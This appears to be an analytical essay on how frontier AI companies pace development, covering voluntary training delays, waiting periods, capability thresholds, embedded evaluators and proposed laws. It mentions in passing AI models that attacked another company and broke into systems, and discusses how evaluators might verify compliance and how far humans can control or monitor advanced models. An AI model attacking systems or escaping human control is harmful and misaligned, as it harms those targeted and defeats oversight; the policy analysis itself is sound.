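Developers delayed longest when they had the most time to spare. OpenAI waited about seven months when no competitor was close, and Anthropic waited four months when it believed it was several months ahead. Once the two companies were level, the delays shrank to weeks. The median lead between companies since 2024 is three months, so OpenAI's two-week pause in August would use up about a seventh of a typical lead, and Anthropic's six-week delay would use up almost half.

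This fits the idea that companies delay only as long as they can tolerate the losses, but seven cases are too few to establish it. The long delays also postponed only release, while most of the short ones postponed training. A company might accept four months of lost sales and still refuse to stop training for four months, however large its lead.

The work itself may also have taken only a few weeks. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing the frontier means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period. Anthropic's criteria for sending engineers back to their old teams worked this way. If a company ends a delay as soon as it meets its own standard, a short delay may mean that there was little to fix, or that the company set the standard low because it was in a hurry.

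Telling these explanations apart would require a case in which the safety work took longer than the developer's lead. The Mythos delay comes closest. GPT-5.5 Pro came out about six weeks before Fable 5, and Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale for those six weeks even though OpenAI's model was the best customers could buy. But Anthropic knew it had a stronger model in reserve, so it had not really fallen behind.

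Anthropic's current delay could provide a better test in January. If the security and alignment work is unfinished, the company will have to choose between extending the delay, as it has promised, and starting anyway because Google and OpenAI have moved ahead. If the work is finished on time, the delay won't show which the company would have chosen.

### Forced and chosen delays

The delays that followed incidents are weaker evidence of a company's willingness to give up its lead. After its models had attacked another company, OpenAI risked further attacks, legal trouble and resignations if it carried on as before. Stopping for two weeks may have been the better choice even for a company that cared only about winning.

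GPT-4, Mythos and the delay to pretraining are better evidence, because in each case the developer could have gone ahead without an immediate crisis. Even so, the developers were not entirely free to choose. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi accepts that Anthropic sacrificed a lot, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them not visible to the public, forced it to. The delay to pretraining also followed a summer of break-ins by AI models, which gave any developer reason to improve its security.

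The pauses that followed incidents show that a developer can stop some of its most important training at short notice and resume it without losing its place near the front. A pause commitment relies on the same ability, but the plans call for a halt before any damage occurs, based on a test result. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent example of such a halt.

### Doubts about Anthropic's delay

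Tech Trenches makes the fullest case for scepticism about the six weeks. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. A company short of chips, for instance, could announce a delay when its training run was going to start late anyway.

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, filed on 26 October. It told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), and it listed this among the risks to its business. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the same fact as a risk before it went public and as leadership on safety afterwards.

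The earlier disclosure makes the announcement less newsworthy but the delay more credible. Companies can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus, so Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic probably did move something. The prospectus gave only the risk of theft as a reason, while Amodei also cited alignment. Anthropic may have lengthened one delay and widened its purpose, or the two documents may describe different delays.

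Another objection is that Anthropic kept releasing products. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. On 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it said answered up to 30% faster and cost 20% less than the previous versions, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026). These releases are consistent with a delay in pretraining, because the company had already trained those models, but they do mean that customers had noticed no slowdown by the end of November.

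The 14-day rule is even harder to check. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. Research on making a model follow instructions reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei does not say that anyone outside the company checks compliance during the two weeks or publishes a record of what the new model was used for.

Embedded evaluators could do some of this. Anthropic has taken in staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, who could in principle compare its training schedule with its public statements and check which projects used a new model. But Zvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they still lack full access. To confirm a delay, they would also need to see Anthropic's original plans.

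Meanwhile, Tech Trenches reported that METR's staff, who worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, found that the company's pace had doubled and attributed around 80% of the increase to its own use of AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's finding with Amodei's appeals for a slower pace.

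A company can delay a training run and still be speeding up. Suppose Anthropic now makes progress twice as fast as before. If it stopped completely for six weeks of a year, it would make 92 weeks' worth of progress at its old pace in the other 46. That is about 12% less than without the stop, but 77% more than in a full year at the old pace. The actual delay holds up only pretraining, so it probably reduces progress by less. A six-week delay can therefore be a real sacrifice in the race with OpenAI and Google but do little to slow AI development as a whole.

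### How the companies answered

Amodei wrote his October post in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had questioned whether Anthropic's conduct matched its stated principles. Calvin cited Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research, and its dropping of the promise to pause. Amodei answered with nine decisions, including delaying Mythos, that he said had cost the company money and improved safety. He described the computing deals and research spending as ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's other examples better.

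His list is evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives something up to be cautious. It doesn't show whether the company is slowing down overall, because the spending Calvin listed pushes it to go faster and is much easier to measure. Zvi read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not pace the frontier by itself, apart from admitting evaluators, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement. A month later, Amodei called full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, dangerous for any company to attempt.

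Amodei does not dispute METR's finding on the speed of development. He wrote in November that "now everything is happening faster", and he treats this as a reason to slow down. When Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised to take as long as the company needed to be confident that its models would remain safe and under human control, regardless of commercial or political pressure.

Altman defended OpenAI's August pause by writing that the company had always said it would act if its models' capabilities were outrunning its work on safety and alignment. Freedman was less certain that either company would give itself enough time. He told Axios that the length and thoroughness of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

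## Getting time by agreement or law

A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. If all developers slow down together, their relative positions stay the same, so none of them needs a lead in order to slow down.

A joint slowdown, whether companies agree to it or a law imposes it, removes the need for the first three of the six premises behind the plans for a single leader. It does not require anyone to know who is ahead, any lead to outlast the safety work, or any company to volunteer to give up its lead. The extra time must still reduce the risk, and the world must still be in an acceptable state when that time runs out. The second condition is easier to meet if the agreement or law also makes the slower developers adopt safeguards.

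A joint slowdown also adds three premises:

- The rule covers every developer that matters.
- Someone can check that they comply.
- Developers outside the rule do not catch up.

The last of these replaces the old premise that rivals do not overtake the leader. If a law binds only American companies, those companies no longer need leads over one another, but the United States still needs a lead over China.

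### From an option to slow down to a speed limit

Before the proposals of 2026, OpenAI had already suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI improves each year, though it did not propose a rate. It also suggested that an international authority could inspect their systems.

In June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Anthropic said the same month that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous work, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

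More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, made a similar request in July in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to set a common pace. They asked the US government to support international work to develop those means.

The letter's signatories asked only for the ability to slow down later, as Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. People could therefore sign it without believing that it was already time to slow down. However, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) described the letter as a call to slow down.

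Amodei did think so by September, when he proposed three steps (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). First, every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, which might include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

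A company can take only the first of these steps alone. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is probably the main difficulty, as it is for OpenAI's promise to assist a rival. Because legislation takes time, Amodei also wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards together, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

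On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could help outsiders see what a company is doing, but they don't limit how fast it develops AI.

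In November, Amodei outlined a law that would apply only to companies at the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators can block a model's release, training or internal use.
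3. All frontier companies take in embedded evaluators.
4. Companies wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. The wait is 60 to 90 days at first, an agency can extend it, and safety work is exempt.
5. Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Only the fourth and fifth principles are meant to slow development in general. Under the fifth, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, but he doesn't specify the thresholds and would have an expert agency set them.

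Altman and Brockman published their own proposal a few hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. They therefore want to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Companies would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. The test at the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

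Altman and Brockman say shared standards would keep careful companies from being put at a disadvantage. They cite OpenAI's pause in September, which they say did real harm to its competitive position, and complain that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

The two proposals differ most on enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to give regulators the power to block models, while OpenAI does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

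### One waiting period, two developers

Suppose the leader finishes a model on day 0 and a follower finishes an equally good one on day 60. Building the next model takes 120 days of research with the old model, or 60 days with the new one. Without a waiting period, the leader finishes its next model on day 60 and the follower on day 120.

Now suppose both must wait 90 days before using their new models for this research. During the wait, the leader does three quarters of the research with its old model. It completes the rest in 15 days with the new model and finishes on day 105. The follower does the same 60 days later and finishes on day 165. Each company finishes 45 days later than it would have without the wait, and the lead is still 60 days.

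If the rule binds only the leader, the follower can use its new model immediately and finishes on day 120, 15 days after the leader, which has lost 45 days of its lead. If the same happens with the next generation, the leader loses another 45 days and ends up 30 days behind.

In general, if a new model speeds up research by a factor of k, a wait of w days delays the next model by

w(1 − 1/k) days,

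provided that the research would take at least w days with the old model. The table shows the results for a leader that starts 60 days ahead:

| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 60-day wait | Lead left if only the leader waits 60 days | Delay from a 90-day wait | Lead left if only the leader waits 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5 days | 55 days | 8 days | 52 days |
| 2 times | 30 days | 30 days | 45 days | 15 days |
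| 3 times | 40 days | 20 days | 60 days | None |
| 10 times | 54 days | 6 days | 81 days | 21 days behind |

If the rule binds both companies, the lead is 60 days in every row.

The exemption for safety work may matter as much as the delay. If the new model doubles the speed of research, safety researchers can do 180 days' worth of work during a 90-day wait, while capability researchers do 90. Plans that rely on AI labour need this kind of advantage for safety research, and a single leader can't make its rivals adopt it.

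The wording of the rule could undo these benefits. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The follower's model only matches the leader's, so it doesn't advance the frontier and the follower would not have to wait. A law with this wording would formally apply to everyone but would often bind only the leader. For legislation, Amodei refers to a model with "significantly greater capabilities" but doesn't specify greater than what. Comparing each model with the same company's previous one would solve the problem.

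Capability thresholds affect the gap differently, because the leader reaches a threshold first and has to stop until it has built the required safeguards, while the follower keeps going. If the leader needs five months to build them, a follower two months behind that also starts from scratch at the threshold passes it two months after the leader. But if the follower prepares its safeguards early or copies the leader's, both may pass at about the same time. A threshold can therefore shrink a lead even if it applies to everyone. That would make the threshold less attractive to the leader, though it would also spread safeguards to the companies behind.

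### What evaluators can check

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not which model its researchers use, so enforcing a waiting period depends on people inside the company. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, and says the evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

To check whether a company complied with a waiting period, evaluators would need to know when training ended, who used the model after that, and for which projects. Usage logs could show much of this. Evaluators would also have to understand the research well enough to tell whether a project the company calls safety work is really meant to make models more capable.

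Zvi reported that companies still withhold some of the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. This is a particular problem for a waiting period, because the research a company most wants to keep secret is likely to be the capability research the rule restricts.

It also matters who chooses what the evaluators can't see. If a company broke the rule in three of its projects, evaluators who could see a random half of all its projects would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the three. If the company chose which half to show them, it could hide all three.

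Evaluators must also be able to tell someone what they find. For example, Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about its speed. A regulator with a right to the full report could act on such evidence without making trade secrets public.

OpenAI's thresholds would need a measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate. It proposes *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

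exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces, so a lower number is better. But the number also depends on the text and on how the model divides it. A model with a perplexity of 4 would score 16 if the pieces were twice as long, even though its predictions would be just as good.

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies could make their figures comparable by using the same text and the same units. The reasoning problem is harder to solve, because a company could make a model much more useful through reasoning without moving it any closer to a perplexity threshold. Outsiders also can't verify the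 figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

### Who would benefit from the rules

Critics often object that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves. Freedom Bunker cites Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who argues that companies with large legal teams end up writing the rules aimed at them and shutting out newcomers. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. One of the company's leading lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

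The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are largely wary of the industry. Amodei's law would also exempt smaller companies, but it would start to apply to a newcomer just as that company began to threaten the leaders.

Other critics accuse Anthropic of wanting the government to hold its competitors back until it catches up. As the example above shows, a company that is behind gains nothing from a waiting period that applies equally to every company's new models, because the gap stays the same. It gains if only models that advance the frontier have to wait. The stronger complaint about an equal wait is that it preserves the companies' current ranking.

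### Mistakes by regulators

Le Pogam also calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who would control it. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* opposed imposing standards on automated AI research at that time, mainly out of doubt that policymakers could design them well.

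The institutions are largely missing too. OpenAI proposed a regulatory framework in June, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified the override of state laws in much more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors the system would depend on.

These objections are stronger against capability thresholds than against a waiting period. To set a threshold, a regulator has to know which abilities are dangerous and what safeguards would be enough. With a waiting period, the regulator mainly has to decide whether a new model is significantly better than the last. If it wrongly requires a 90-day wait, the company loses at most 90 days. A wrong threshold could block a safe model indefinitely or let a dangerous one through.

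Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Both would help if the federal regulator were too lenient, but not if it were too strict. Zvi supports both ideas but doubts that a law could prevent a determined company from gaming its risk assessments.

### China and the White House

Freedom Bunker objects that Amodei's law would bind only American companies. Only the leading country would then have to wait. Chinese models that set national records in 2026 were a median of 5.1 months, or about 155 days, behind. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would reduce the US lead by 45 days per generation, so the lead would last a little over three generations. If each one made research ten times faster, the lead would last less than two.

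The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models. Amodei also wants to combine the law with tighter controls on chip exports and China's access to overseas data centres. Zvi thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up. But if AI speeds up research as much as Amodei fears, only an agreement that includes China could allow many such delays. So far the two countries have agreed on steps such as a hotline for reporting incidents.

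The Trump administration is a more immediate obstacle. In September, Trump dismissed the call to pace frontier AI development, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, argued that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he really believes that frontier AI could end humanity.

Members of Congress have been more receptive. On 16 September, a group of House members from both parties urged their leaders to respond to recent "warning shots" from AI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). But Trump could veto a bill, and because of competition law, the companies may need his administration's support even for a voluntary agreement.

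Such an agreement might also leave out an important competitor. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told AI companies in September to police themselves without forming a cartel or asking anyone's permission. Meta ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index that month, so other developers could not safely ignore it.

### Whether slowing down is enough

Häggström thinks only stopping is adequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the six waits would add only 84 days.

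On the same assumption, six 90-day waits would add 540 days, or about a year and a half. But companies would keep working with their older models during each wait. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the waits would delay the last generation by 270 days, or about nine months. That is less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, so the agency would have to lengthen the waits, or the rest of the time would have to come from the thresholds.

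Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain the third belief. Zvi also wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, since the objection about authoritarian states would no longer apply.

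Häggström criticizes Amodei for making the longer waits depend on what competitors do. He supports a position called Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness (SURA), under which a company stops whether or not others follow. The company needs neither a lead nor an agreement to do this, but its rivals can continue unless its decision changes their minds or persuades governments to act. Scott Alexander argued against SURA in November, and Zvi and the programmer Vitalik Buterin defended it.

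A halt imposed on everyone would depend on the same three premises as a joint slowdown, and outsiders would have longer to catch up. Compliance might be easier to check, though, because a large training run requires a great many chips, while secretly using an existing model for research can look much like ordinary work.

### What is already law

By early December 2026, none of the American proposals for a speed limit had become law. Amodei had published an outline but no bill. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), but Congress had not passed it. Embedded evaluators, the White House accord and Anthropic's 14-day wait were all voluntary.

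The US government's November rule on overseas data centres could help keep China from catching up, but it doesn't require American companies to slow down.

The laws that California, New York and the European Union have passed mainly concern safety frameworks and disclosure, not the pace of development. Even a duty to disclose can be hard to apply. The EU's AI Act requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of this requirement uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it told EU regulators about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal.
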